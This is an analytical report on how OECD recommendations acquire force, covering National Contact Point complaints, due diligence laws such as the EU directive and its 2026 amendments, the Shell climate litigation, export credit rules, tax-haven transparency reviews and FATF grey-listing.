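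The official figures do not show how often people harmed by a company end up better off, but OECD Watch has tried to count this for complaints by NGOs and communities. Of the 18 such cases that ended in 2017, 13 brought no remedy, according to its *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2018). *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2019) reports that only two cases brought any the following year. For 2021, *State of Remedy 2021* (2022) found no case that had led directly to better conditions on the ground or any other tangible remedy. Both of that year's full agreements involved promises to adopt human rights policies or due diligence. A study of 250 complaints made since the procedure began concluded that the vast majority of accepted cases had neither ended the misconduct nor compensated the victims nor changed the company's behaviour, according to SOMO's *OECD watchdog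 calls for reform of failing complaint system*.

These figures come from a network that supports complainants and campaigns for binding laws. The annual counts are small and leave out complaints by trade unions and individuals. They are still consistent with the OECD's figures, which count agreements whatever they contain. For 2024, OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* reports three agreements through NCPs and one outside the procedure, while the OECD reports seven for complainants of every kind. An agreement may consist of a new head-office policy that does nothing for the people who were harmed. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed business practices, but argues that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly.

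### What a finding can cost a company

Because an NCP imposes no penalty, a finding harms a company only if other people act on it. The most obvious harm is publicity, which Van der Neut says the procedure attracts when it begins, when it ends and again at follow-up. He adds that auditors who rate companies on social and environmental conduct may take a finding into account, campaigners can use it as leverage in negotiations, and judges may use it to interpret vague legal duties. Some countries have since written parts of the Guidelines into law, which gives that last possibility more weight.

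But most NCPs limit publicity. OECD Watch's *NCP Evaluations*, which scores 51 NCPs on their procedures, found only seven that let complainants publish their own complaint and talk about its progress. Only three do not let companies remain anonymous. Even when the result is public, a retailer that depends on its reputation with shoppers has more to lose than a mining contractor most people have never heard of.

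Investors can be a more direct source of pressure because complainants may bring a case against them. In 2013 a complaint about a Korean steel company's project in India led to an agreement with the managers of a large Dutch pension fund. OECD Watch's *Quarterly Case Update June 2013* (2013) records that, in a related case, the Norwegian NCP criticised the manager of Norway's state oil fund for refusing to co-operate. A Swiss case in 2024 concerned Lombard Odier, a bank with a stake in a hotel operator that unions accused of breaking labour rights. After mediation, the bank agreed to join a proposal to bring investors together and press the operator to comply. The operator would then hear the criticism from shareholders as well as a union, though the agreement did not oblige it to do anything.

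A government can also make its support for a company depend on how the company responds to a complaint. Embassies help companies find customers, and state agencies finance or insure their exports. Canada applied this condition in 2015, in a complaint about a mine in Tibet run by the Vancouver-based company China Gold International Resources. The company did not respond to the NCP's offer to mediate, and the NCP said this would count against it if it applied for trade support or export finance.

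Canada's procedures now let the NCP recommend that the government's trade service withdraw all support from such a company, and that two export finance bodies refuse it future support, according to the OECD's *Promoting Responsible Business Conduct through Trade and Investment*. When Germany grants trade support or chooses companies for trade missions, it considers whether they have taken part constructively in complaints. In 2025, 17 per cent of NCPs told the officials who decide on state support how companies had behaved in complaints. That is about nine NCPs, or roughly a quarter of those that have ever received a complaint.

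The penalty applies to companies that stay away or act in bad faith, not to those that breach the Guidelines. Uber accepted the NCP's good offices and Shein attended mediation, so under these rules both could probably have kept state support despite the findings against them. The threat of losing support also matters little to a company that does not need the government's help. But for an exporter that relies on state insurance, that loss may be the most serious consequence an NCP can bring about, because it costs the company money whether or not anyone reads the final statement.

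### Why the offices differ so much

Governments can set up their NCPs as they like, provided the offices are equally effective, a standard the OECD calls "functional equivalence". In 2025, 20 of the 52 NCPs belonged to a single ministry or agency. Eleven brought several ministries together, and another 14 also gave seats to groups such as business associations and unions. Four consisted of outside experts appointed by the government, and the remaining three combined these models.

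A ministry can find it awkward to judge a company that it also helps. Türkiye's NCP sits in the body that provides investment incentives, and Morocco's in the agency that promotes exports and investment. The OECD sees this arrangement as an advantage, because the NCP can influence trade policy from within, but only if it can act independently and impartially. If the NCP criticises an investor that its colleagues have spent months trying to attract, those colleagues may have the most to lose.

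Resources vary as widely as structure. The network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, with seven in the best-resourced office and a tenth of one person in the smallest. A quarter of all NCP staff were new that year. Experience is also uneven. Five NCPs received more than half of the new complaints, while most have received no more than two in three years. Only 29 per cent of NCPs have the equivalent of more than two full-time staff, including all four that made findings in the cases described here (the Netherlands, France, Norway and the UK). But having more staff does not guarantee findings. Croatia's NCP is among the best-staffed, yet it received its first complaint in August 2025.

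The rules also leave open whether an NCP judges a company's compliance with the Guidelines. The French NCP's bylaws let it do so if it thinks this would make the Guidelines more effective. An NCP without such a bylaw, or with a minister who dislikes the practice, can end a case with recommendations and never say whether the company did anything wrong.

### What peer review has fixed

NCPs began reviewing one another voluntarily in 2009, but seven had not been reviewed by the end of 2024. The 2023 update of the Guidelines made reviews compulsory, on a seven-year cycle that began in 2025. For each review, officials from other NCPs spend two or three days in the country and meet the NCP, other parts of government, businesses, unions and campaigners. After the NCP under review has checked the draft report for errors, an OECD working party approves it. The NCP must report a year later on what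 it has done in response, and the working party may ask for a second report.

The voluntary reviews led to improvements. Eight NCPs reported in 2025 on 68 recommendations from the previous year. They had fully carried out 36, partly carried out 25 and not carried out seven. NCPs found changes to their structure and budget the hardest, because these need the approval of ministers who did not take part in the review. A reviewer can persuade an NCP to update its website or set up an advisory board, but the finance ministry decides whether it gets another member of staff. Delegates to the Working Group on Bribery described the same obstacle.

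The first compulsory reviews are due to finish in 2026, so it is too early to see their effect. They should at least reach the offices that never volunteered. But reviewers may have little experience. Mauritius, which adhered to the Guidelines only in September 2024, is reviewing Belgium alongside Sweden, and Croatia is reviewing Italy alongside Canada. New offices may learn a lot from reviewing, but they are less likely to notice where an established one has gone wrong. The reviews also examine how an NCP works without reopening its cases, so a complainant who thinks an NCP protected a company gets no second hearing.

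### Should an NCP judge companies at all?

Most NCPs do not make determinations, and there is a reasonable case for leaving it that way. An NCP cannot order compensation, so complainants can get something concrete only if the company agrees. A company will speak more freely to an office that cannot later condemn it. An NCP also has no power to demand documents or question witnesses, so its findings may rest on incomplete evidence, as they did when Shein withheld financial details. Mediation has sometimes worked well. In 2024, the OECD found that when both sides engaged in good faith, only 19 per cent of cases ended without agreement.

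This argument holds only if the company takes part. In the five years to 2024, about half of the cases that ended without agreement did so because the company refused. If an NCP can only mediate, a company can end the case by refusing. OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2020* (2021) therefore asked governments to make NCPs continue their investigation after a refusal and issue a determination when they find a breach. Mediation also does not ensure a good agreement. According to OECD Watch's *Guiding role of NCP*, only two of the 51 NCPs actively guide the parties towards agreements that advance the Guidelines and address past harm.

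The parties in the Bonsucro case settled after the NCP had ruled, which suggests that a finding need not prevent a settlement. But this is only one case, and the settlement came three years after the ruling. The annual figures do not show whether the prospect of a determination makes companies more willing to mediate. Refusals to mediate fell from 64 per cent of cases without agreement in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2025, but NCPs also made determinations in a slightly smaller share of those cases in 2025. There are only a couple of dozen such cases each year.

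On balance the case for allowing determinations is stronger, because without them a company gains by refusing to talk. Determinations may still make companies less candid in mediation, but NCPs could address much of that problem by having different people mediate and write the findings. In the Shein case the same office did both. If an outside mediator passed nothing on to the people drafting the statement, a company could speak openly but would still risk an adverse finding if it walked away. This needs more people, though, and 15 NCPs have less than one full-time member of staff.

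## How did OECD recommendations become law?

An NCP's finding against a company carries no fine, but a legislature can write the same standard into a statute that imposes fines. The OECD has mapped 21 legislative measures on human rights, labour and environmental due diligence in 11 jurisdictions. These measures usually begin with a voluntary text that governments, companies and campaigners spent years negotiating. A government that wants a binding rule can refer to that text, or copy its steps, instead of starting again. The statute, trade agreement or court judgment then adds the penalty.

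### Minerals from eastern Congo

Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo have long taxed or run mines that produce gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, metals used in phones, cars and jewellery. In May 2011 the OECD Council recommended that companies follow a new guidance on buying minerals from conflict zones. It set out five steps:

1. Set up management systems, including records of where minerals come from.
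2. Identify and assess risks in the supply chain.
3. Respond to those risks.
4. Have independent auditors check the smelters and refiners.
5. Report publicly every year.

Smelters matter most because ore from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred of them, and after smelting it is hard to tell where the metal came from.

Congress passed the best-known American law on the subject, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, ten months before the OECD adopted its guidance. The law required companies listed in the United States to disclose whether their products contained these minerals from Congo or its nine neighbours, and to describe their due diligence. It left most of the content of that due diligence open, so in August 2012 the SEC required companies to use a nationally or internationally recognised framework. The OECD's was the only one the SEC could find. A recommendation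 to governments thus became, in practice, the required method for any listed company that had reason to think its minerals came from the region.

The law required companies to file a report but did not forbid them to buy from armed groups. A company risked legal liability if its report was misleading. The SEC expected the rule to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion at first. The US Government Accountability Office reported that most of the companies that filed in 2014, the first year, could not establish where their minerals came from.

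The rule soon weakened, although Congress had not changed the statute. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that the rule violated companies' freedom of speech by forcing them to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" In April 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the due diligence report.

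The European Union copied the guidance more directly. Regulation 2017/821, which has applied since January 2021, names the OECD text and requires importers of the four metals and their ores to follow its steps. It covers conflict zones anywhere in the world but applies only to importers of ores and metals above certain volumes, so a company that imports finished phones is exempt. Member states enforce it. Congo had made the OECD's due diligence compulsory for its own mineral traders by 2012, and that year it suspended two Chinese-owned trading houses that had not carried it out.

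### Did the minerals laws help Congolese miners?

Buyers reacted to Dodd-Frank before the SEC had written its rule. Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in three eastern provinces in September 2010. When he lifted the ban the following March, many foreign buyers stayed away because an industry scheme was about to bar ore without proof of origin, which most mines could not provide. Miners lost their income, and some called Dodd-Frank "Obama's law".

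*Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compares infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with deaths elsewhere, before and after the law. It estimates that the law raised the probability of an infant dying by at least 143 per cent, and finds signs that mothers were using less health care. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) follows conflict up to 2015. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 per cent and looting by 51 per cent compared with the years before the law. One explanation is that armed groups that lost their income from taxing tin and tantalum moved to gold, which is much easier to smuggle, or robbed civilians.

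Supporters of the law reply that armed groups lost control of many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and field surveys have found armed men at far fewer of these than at gold mines. They also blame the president's ban, which affected the same places in the same months. That overlap makes the early estimates hard to interpret, but the rise in violence continued after the ban ended in March 2011. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office found no evidence that the SEC rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and associated it with more violence around small gold mines. The evidence of harm in the first years is stronger than the evidence of any lasting benefit to the region.

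Part of the trouble was that the American law left out a distinction in the OECD guidance, which tells companies to stop buying from suppliers linked to armed groups or serious abuses, but to keep trading and press for improvement where the problems are less severe. The law instead required a report on minerals from ten named countries, so the cheapest way for a company to avoid the report was to buy elsewhere.

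### From the Guidelines to European statutes

The general due diligence process in the Guidelines became law by a longer route. Governments added it in 2011, drawing on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The OECD later set it out as six steps: adopt a policy, identify harms, prevent or stop them, check the results, report on them, and help repair the damage.

France acted first, after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for European brands. Its vigilance law of March 2017 applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan that maps risks among their subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and includes checks, remedies and a way to raise the alarm. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order a company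 to comply, and victims can sue for damages. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal group La Poste to improve its plan, the first such ruling on the merits. Campaigners have also used the law against the oil company TotalEnergies. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that the company must account for the emissions its customers produce when they burn its oil and gas, as Sarliève (2026) reports in *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*

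Germany tried a voluntary approach first. In 2016 the government set a target for half of all companies with more than 500 employees to have human rights due diligence in place by 2020, and warned that it might legislate if they fell short. Its survey found that between 13 and 17 per cent had done so. The supply chain law that followed took effect in January 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A federal agency enforces it and can fine the largest companies up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the law gives victims no new right to sue.

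Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, uses the OECD text most directly. It requires companies to carry out due diligence in accordance with the OECD Guidelines, and a consumer authority can fine those that do not.

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which entered into force in July 2024, was meant to replace this patchwork with one set of rules for the single market. It adopted the OECD's six steps and gave victims a common right to compensation, its strongest addition to what an NCP can offer.

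### What the amendments removed

An amendment in April 2025 postponed the directive, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cut its content before it had applied to any company. The table draws on summaries by the accountants' federation Accountancy Europe (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) and the European Commission.

| | Directive of 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
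| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to sue | One rule for the whole EU | Left to each country's law |
| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | Removed |
| Review of the company's own measures | Every year | Every five years |
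| First application to companies | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The new thresholds removed about 70 per cent of the companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a research and campaign group, 2,907 remain, in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. That count comes from SOMO, which campaigned for the directive.

The companies still covered also have less to do. They start by broadly assessing where harm is most likely, using only information that is reasonably available, and may concentrate on the worst problems. A company that deals with serious harms first cannot be penalised for not addressing a less serious one. The legislators deleted the duty to review whether the rules on liability and penalties work, as Clifford Chance notes, so no scheduled report will assess whether victims are worse off without the common rule.

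Governments may weaken their national laws too. The 2024 directive was not meant to justify weaker protection at home, but the 2026 text lets governments adjust their existing due diligence laws to match it, "in particular their scope". France and Germany could therefore exempt companies that their own laws now cover. Germany's cabinet had already approved a bill in September 2025 to abolish the reporting duty and reserve fines for serious breaches. The amendments also widened the list of core duties on which governments may not go beyond the directive. Governments can still set stricter rules for particular products or situations, but not for due diligence in general or for a whole industry.

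For now, the directive binds only governments, which have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law. Companies are subject to the French, German and Norwegian laws and the minerals regulation, but will have no obligations under the directive until 26 July 2029.

### How far a court will go

A court can use an OECD text that no legislature has enacted, as the Dutch climate case against Shell shows. The environmental group Milieudefensie and its allies sued under a general rule of Dutch civil law that makes it unlawful to breach unwritten standards of proper conduct. The judge must decide what those standards require, and the claimants cited the OECD Guidelines and the UN principles.

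In May 2021 the Hague District Court (2021) ordered Shell to cut its group-wide net emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers who burn Shell's fuel, but for these Shell had to make a serious effort rather than guarantee a result. Golia and Hoff (2021) explain that the court used the non-binding texts to establish that everyone accepts that companies must respect human rights. Because the content of the UN principles was universally endorsed, the court held that it was "irrelevant" whether Shell had committed itself to them, according to Castle (2021), a barrister's note on the case.

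In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) accepted that Shell had a duty of care on climate, based on human rights and the OECD Guidelines, but overturned the order to cut emissions by a set amount. The court described the Guidelines as non-binding, noted that Shell had endorsed the 2011 version, and quoted the new 2023 environment chapter at length. It held that it could not impose a minimum cut, as Columbia Law School's *Milieudefensie v Shell* (2024) sets out. The Guidelines' commentary says companies should set short-, medium- and long-term targets, including for customers' emissions where applicable, but gives no percentage, and the judges found no scientific agreement on what share of the global cut an individual oil company should bear.

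The court also doubted that an order would work, a point the law firm Loyens & Loeff calls central to the court's reasoning. About two-thirds of the emissions from the fuels Shell sells come from fuel that other companies produced. Shell could meet much of a target by no longer reselling that fuel, and its customers could buy the same fuel from someone else. This is another case of leakage, used here as a legal defence. The claimants could answer that every seller can make the same argument, so no seller would ever be bound.

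When the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026, Shell argued that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, expects the judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. It also reports that Germany's highest civil court declined in May 2026 to set such limits in climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. So far, a judge may use an OECD text to find that a duty exists, but no Dutch or German appeal court has used one to decide how much a company must do.

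### Export credits: a safe harbour

The Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits got its force differently, by protecting governments that follow it. Governments lend money to foreign buyers, or insure such loans, so that the buyers will choose their exporters. If Canada offers an airline a cheap loan to buy Canadian jets, Brazil has a reason to offer a cheaper one, and taxpayers in both countries end up subsidising the airline. Since 1978 the Arrangement's members, mostly OECD governments, have limited this competition by agreeing on loan terms. The buyer must normally pay at least 15 per cent up front and repay the loan within a set period, at or above a minimum interest rate. A government that plans to depart from the terms must tell the others, who may match its offer.

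The Arrangement is a self-described "Gentlemen's Agreement" and not a formal OECD act. But the binding subsidy rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exempt export credits from their ban on export subsidies if the credits comply with the interest rate provisions of a certain international undertaking. The rules do not name the undertaking, but they describe it by the number of members it had in 1979, and only the Arrangement fits that description.

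In 1999 the WTO ruled that Brazil's interest rate support for buyers of Embraer aircraft was a prohibited subsidy. The following year it authorised Canada, home of the rival manufacturer Bombardier, to retaliate by up to C$344 million a year. Brazil then rewrote its scheme to respect the Arrangement's minimum interest rates, and in 2001 a WTO panel accepted the new scheme as written. Brazil had never joined the Arrangement, which was an informal agreement, but following it was the easiest way to stay within WTO subsidy rules.

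The exception also changes whenever the Arrangement does. A WTO panel in the same dispute remarked that this left a small group of governments free to define the exemption and change it as they saw fit. Governments outside the group can reasonably resent this. The system also has gaps. China, a very large provider of export credit, has not joined the Arrangement. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing.

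### When a voluntary text can become law

The text has to be precise enough that an official can tell whether someone followed it. Officials can easily check compliance with a set interest rate or a requirement to audit smelters, but not with an instruction to "respect human rights." The French parliament wanted to fine companies up to €10 million for failing to draw up a proper vigilance plan. The Constitutional Council struck out the fine in March 2017 because it held that terms such as "human rights" and "reasonable vigilance measures" were too vague to support a punishment. The duty to have a plan and the right to sue remained. A vague standard can still support a court order or a claim for damages, where a judge works out its meaning case by case, but a fine requires more precise wording.

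A legislature must also want to act, and the OECD cannot make it do so. The Rana Plaza factory collapse prompted France to legislate, and the failure of a voluntary target prompted Germany. In the United States, campaigning about the war in Congo led to a law before the OECD text was ready. The OECD then supplied a method that the SEC could adopt instead of inventing its own.

Recommendations become law more easily when companies want one rule instead of several. A manufacturer that sells in France, Germany and Norway would rather build one due diligence system than three, which is easier if each government starts from the OECD's steps. The European Commission reports that 70 per cent of the businesses that answered its consultation agreed that EU action was needed. Companies that answer such consultations are not typical, and a company can support a common rule without wanting a strict one.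 When political attention turned to competitiveness, the amending directive quoted a report that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden".

That episode shows that a penalty set by legislation lasts only as long as the legislature wants it, and officials can weaken it sooner by not enforcing it, as the SEC's staff did. Legislators can even restrict stricter rules, as the EU has by limiting how far its members may go beyond the directive. The Guidelines are harder to undo because all the governments that adhere to them must agree to any change. OECD Watch has examined how far the amended directive still matches the Guidelines, and the match is clearly weaker than it was. In 2029, a company with 4,000 employees will have no obligations under the directive, but it will still be expected to carry out due diligence under the Guidelines, and a union can still bring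 a complaint against it to an NCP.

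## How did reviews of tax secrecy, money laundering and chemical testing come to carry financial consequences?

Unlike the due diligence laws, reviews of tax secrecy, money laundering and chemical testing acquired financial consequences indirectly. Governments examined one another, and banks, development lenders, tax authorities or chemical regulators then used the results in their own decisions. The work on tax secrecy shows how much this outside use matters, because the OECD made two similar attempts, eleven years apart, and the first largely failed.

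### The first campaign against tax havens

A tax haven charges foreigners little or no tax and tells their home governments little about what they own there. In April 1998 the OECD Council approved a report on harmful tax competition, with Luxembourg and Switzerland abstaining, as the OECD records. Members were to remove the harmful features of their own tax regimes. Havens outside the OECD had to promise reform or face "defensive measures", such as the loss of tax deductions for payments made to them. In June 2000 the OECD named 35 havens and gave them until 31 July 2001 to commit themselves, according to Hishikawa, in *The Death of Tax Havens?*

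The Clinton administration had led the campaign. Its last budget proposed that American taxpayers report payments to havens and lose tax credits on income connected with them. In February 2001 President Bush's new Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, signed a G7 statement that still supported the OECD. In May he ended the American role, saying that the United States did not support efforts to dictate tax policy to other countries, as The Irish Times' *US pulls out of OECD tax controls* reported. The OECD (2001) denied that it wanted to dictate anyone's tax rates, but its members then gave way on several points:

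- The deadline moved to 28 February 2002, according to Inland Revenue (2001), New Zealand's tax authority.
- Havens would not face defensive measures any earlier than OECD members with harmful regimes of their own.
- Havens now had to commit themselves only to transparency and to exchanging information in specific cases, as Owen (2002), in *Offshore Survey*, explains.

By April 2002 the OECD's list of unco-operative tax havens was down to seven. Most of the others had promised to exchange information, but many had promised to do so only if Switzerland, Luxembourg and other financial centres did the same. Few signed the treaties that would have let French or German tax inspectors obtain information from them.

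American withdrawal was only part of the reason. The book chapter *Countering Harmful Tax Practices* argues that the OECD made a strategic mistake by tackling individuals' evasion and multinationals' avoidance in one project, which turned business associations against it. The Clinton administration had already let the other members dilute the parts on avoidance, and had never credibly threatened sanctions. According to the next chapter, *The Swift Return of Tax Competition*, the Bush Treasury removed the rest of those parts but still nominally supported the measures against evasion. The narrower campaign that survived was easier to defend and became the basis of the later success, but in 2002 a haven lost almost nothing by ignoring it.

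### What changed in 2009

In 2008 German investigators obtained stolen customer records from a Liechtenstein bank. In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped customers hide money from the tax authorities. The financial crisis had also left governments short of revenue and voters angry with banks. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, were due to meet in London on 2 April, and several governments wanted sanctions against tax havens. In March, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Liechtenstein announced that they would accept the OECD standard on exchanging tax information.

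At the summit, the leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and that they were ready to use sanctions. The same day, the OECD published a new list that sorted jurisdictions by whether they had signed at least 12 agreements to exchange tax information. Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, the only four in the worst category, left it within a week by promising to comply. Havens signed more than 300 agreements by the end of the year. Some of these were with other havens or with very small economies such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, so the number of signatures was a poor measure of whether a haven had changed.

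The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes was mainly a place for discussion until September 2009, when its members agreed to review one another. It now has 172 members, according to Regfollower, a tax news site. OECD members and tax havens take part on equal terms, which removed the old complaint that rich countries judged small islands by rules they did not follow themselves.

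### How the Global Forum reviews a country

Two experts from other members usually carry out the review with the forum's secretariat. They first examine the law, including whether the tax authority can find out who owns a company and obtain bank records. They then look at practice, including how quickly the authority answers foreign requests. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group approves the report before the full membership adopts it, and the country under review cannot block it alone. Some countries receive too few requests for the reviewers to judge their practice, so in April 2026 the forum assessed Guinea, Montserrat and Niue on their laws alone, as the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026) explains.

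The tax reviewers ask a country's treaty partners about their experience with it, a source of facts that reviewers of foreign bribery lack. If France asks Panama about a bank account and hears nothing for two years, for example, France can tell the forum. For the forum's latest monitoring exercise, 53 members sent more than 800 contributions, according to the OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard* (2026). The forum follows up closely when a country has made no material progress on a recommendation after three years. Seventeen recommendations, concerning ten jurisdictions, have reached that stage.

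Each country receives one of four ratings. The OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026) reports that, of the 135 jurisdictions the forum has fully reviewed since 2016, 91 per cent were rated "Compliant" or "Largely Compliant", 6 per cent "Partially Compliant" and 3 per cent "Non-Compliant". These high marks could reflect real change or lenient grading, but the forum has been willing to fail a rich member. In its first ratings, in November 2013, it rated Luxembourg "Non-Compliant", along with Cyprus, the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands. All four changed their laws or practice and rose to "Largely Compliant" by the end of 2015.

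The Global Forum cannot punish anyone, but other institutions attach financial consequences to its ratings. The World Bank Group restricts the routing of its private investments through jurisdictions that fail the reviews. The European Union uses the ratings as one criterion for its list of unco-operative tax jurisdictions, which dates from December 2017. Member states have agreed to take at least one tax measure against listed jurisdictions, such as refusing deductions for payments to them or withholding tax on those payments. A company that routes royalties through a listed jurisdiction may therefore pay more tax.

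### Did the money come home?

Under the treaties of 2009, governments exchanged information on request, and a tax inspector had to suspect a named person before asking. An evader whom nobody suspected was therefore fairly safe. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which requires foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Other governments wanted similar information, and in 2014 the OECD issued the Common Reporting Standard. Under the standard, banks report foreign customers' accounts to their own tax authority every year, and that authority passes the data to the customers' home countries. By the OECD's count, governments exchanged data on 47 million accounts in 2018, worth about €4.9 trillion, and 123 million in 2022, worth about €12 trillion. Much of the rise came from more countries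 taking part.

The treaties had only a modest effect on deposits at first. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman compared the amounts that residents of each country held in banks in each haven before and after the two places signed a treaty. A treaty cut those deposits by about 11 per cent, but depositors moved most of the money to havens that had no treaty with their home country and brought little of it home. This was leakage again, by savers instead of companies, and it was possible because each treaty covered only one pair of countries.

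Automatic exchange has fewer gaps of this kind, and its estimated effects are larger. In a 2019 OECD paper, O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer associated it with a fall of about 22 per cent in foreigners' deposits in international financial centres. Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated a fall of 11.5 per cent and found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has never adopted the Common Reporting Standard. The United States is therefore now one of the larger gaps in the system, although its pressure did most to open foreign banks.

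By 2023 governments had reported about €126 billion in additional revenue since 2009 from voluntary disclosures and offshore investigations, according to the OECD. These are the governments' own figures, and some account holders came forward because of stolen bank data or national amnesties. Even so, a haven that promised transparency in 2002 and did nothing kept its customers, whereas by 2018 it would have had to explain itself to the banks, lenders and tax authorities its financial industry depended on.

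### The Financial Action Task Force

The best-known reviews with financial consequences are those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which proposals for governing AI sometimes cite as a model. G7 governments and their partners founded it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. Its offices are at the OECD in Paris, but it is a separate body that has about 40 members and makes its own decisions. Nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries. The standards consist of 40 Recommendations, which are not legally binding. They tell governments, for example, to make money laundering a crime and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

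In its early years, FATF relied on peer review and put stronger pressure on only two members, Austria and Turkey. Its members could not even agree to publish a "white list" of countries with good systems, according to Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*. In 2000 they changed course and blacklisted 16 places as non-cooperative within four months, then added eight more the following year. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised the process, and FATF stopped adding names after 2002. By 2006 it had removed every country from the list. It introduced a new procedure in 2007 and the present one in 2010.

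### How a country gets on the list

Reviewers usually visit a country about once a decade and publish a report that FATF calls a mutual evaluation. They check its laws against the 40 Recommendations, then judge how well its system meets 11 goals, known as Immediate Outcomes. Until the current round of reviews, low marks on six of the 11 goals were enough to send a country to a special review group, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. A country that refused to let FATF publish its evaluation on time was also sent there. Countries in the group then had a year to fix the problems before FATF decided whether to list them.

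FATF keeps two lists. The grey list covers countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates while FATF monitors their progress (FATF, 2026). The black list covers countries it considers high-risk. FATF calls on all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include limits on financial dealings. For Myanmar, the only other country on the black list, it asks for closer checks. On 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). They had spent between two and four years on it, and 18 countries remained. Vietnam had missed the May 2025 deadlines for all ten items in its plan. FATF said it would consider further steps if Vietnam made no concrete improvement by February 2027, according to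 a Taiwanese news report (品傳媒, *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國*, 2026).

Politics also affects which countries are listed. In February 2018 Pakistan's allies at first resisted an American and European proposal to grey-list it, but the proposal went ahead after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections. One country's objection was not enough to block the listing, though objections from several might have been.

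### How banks turn a listing into a cost

The grey list has financial consequences because other institutions act on it. FATF itself does not ask anyone to stop doing business with a listed country or to make enhanced checks on its residents. But supervisors in many countries expect banks to take the list into account, and the Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to do so in their risk assessments. Until June 2026, British law required enhanced checks on customers from countries on the grey or black list. It now requires them automatically only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), though firms must still make them wherever they judge the risk to be high.

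Extra checks cost money, and the profit on many accounts is small. Suppose a New York bank earns $40,000 a year handling dollar payments for a small bank in a country that FATF has just grey-listed. If the extra checks cost $60,000 a year, the New York bank saves money by closing the account, even if the small bank is honest. Bankers call this de-risking. The small bank's customers may then wait longer or pay more to receive money from abroad.

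After South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023, Absa, one of its largest banks, warned that some foreign institutions would apply additional controls to South African customers. It expected higher compliance costs and more difficulty reaching international markets (S&P Global, 2023). Local banks in this position have a strong reason to ask their government for reform. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which UCLA summarises, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that their lobbying leads listed countries to improve their laws. A country's largest banks may therefore make the case for reform to the finance ministry, which prosecutors in the bribery system have to do themselves.

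### Does listing really reduce lending?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) provides the main statistical evidence for this mechanism. Morse used quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on banks' cross-border liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt held by foreigners. She compared each country's liabilities while it was on a list with its liabilities at other times, controlling for factors such as economic growth and inflation. Listing reduced these liabilities by about 15 per cent. Morse also found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism.

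Case-Ruchala and Nance then repeated the analysis and found that the result depended on which countries were included. Many countries do not publish all the economic figures that Morse used as controls, and the method drops every quarter with a missing figure. This cut the sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. Removing the controls made almost no difference for the same ten countries, but when Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47 without the controls, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found no effect on foreign holdings of shares and bonds.

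Their test does not show that listing is harmless, because without controls it cannot separate the effect of listing from that of a bad harvest or banking crisis in the same country. But Morse's estimate evidently applies to a small group of countries with good statistics, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the other 37.

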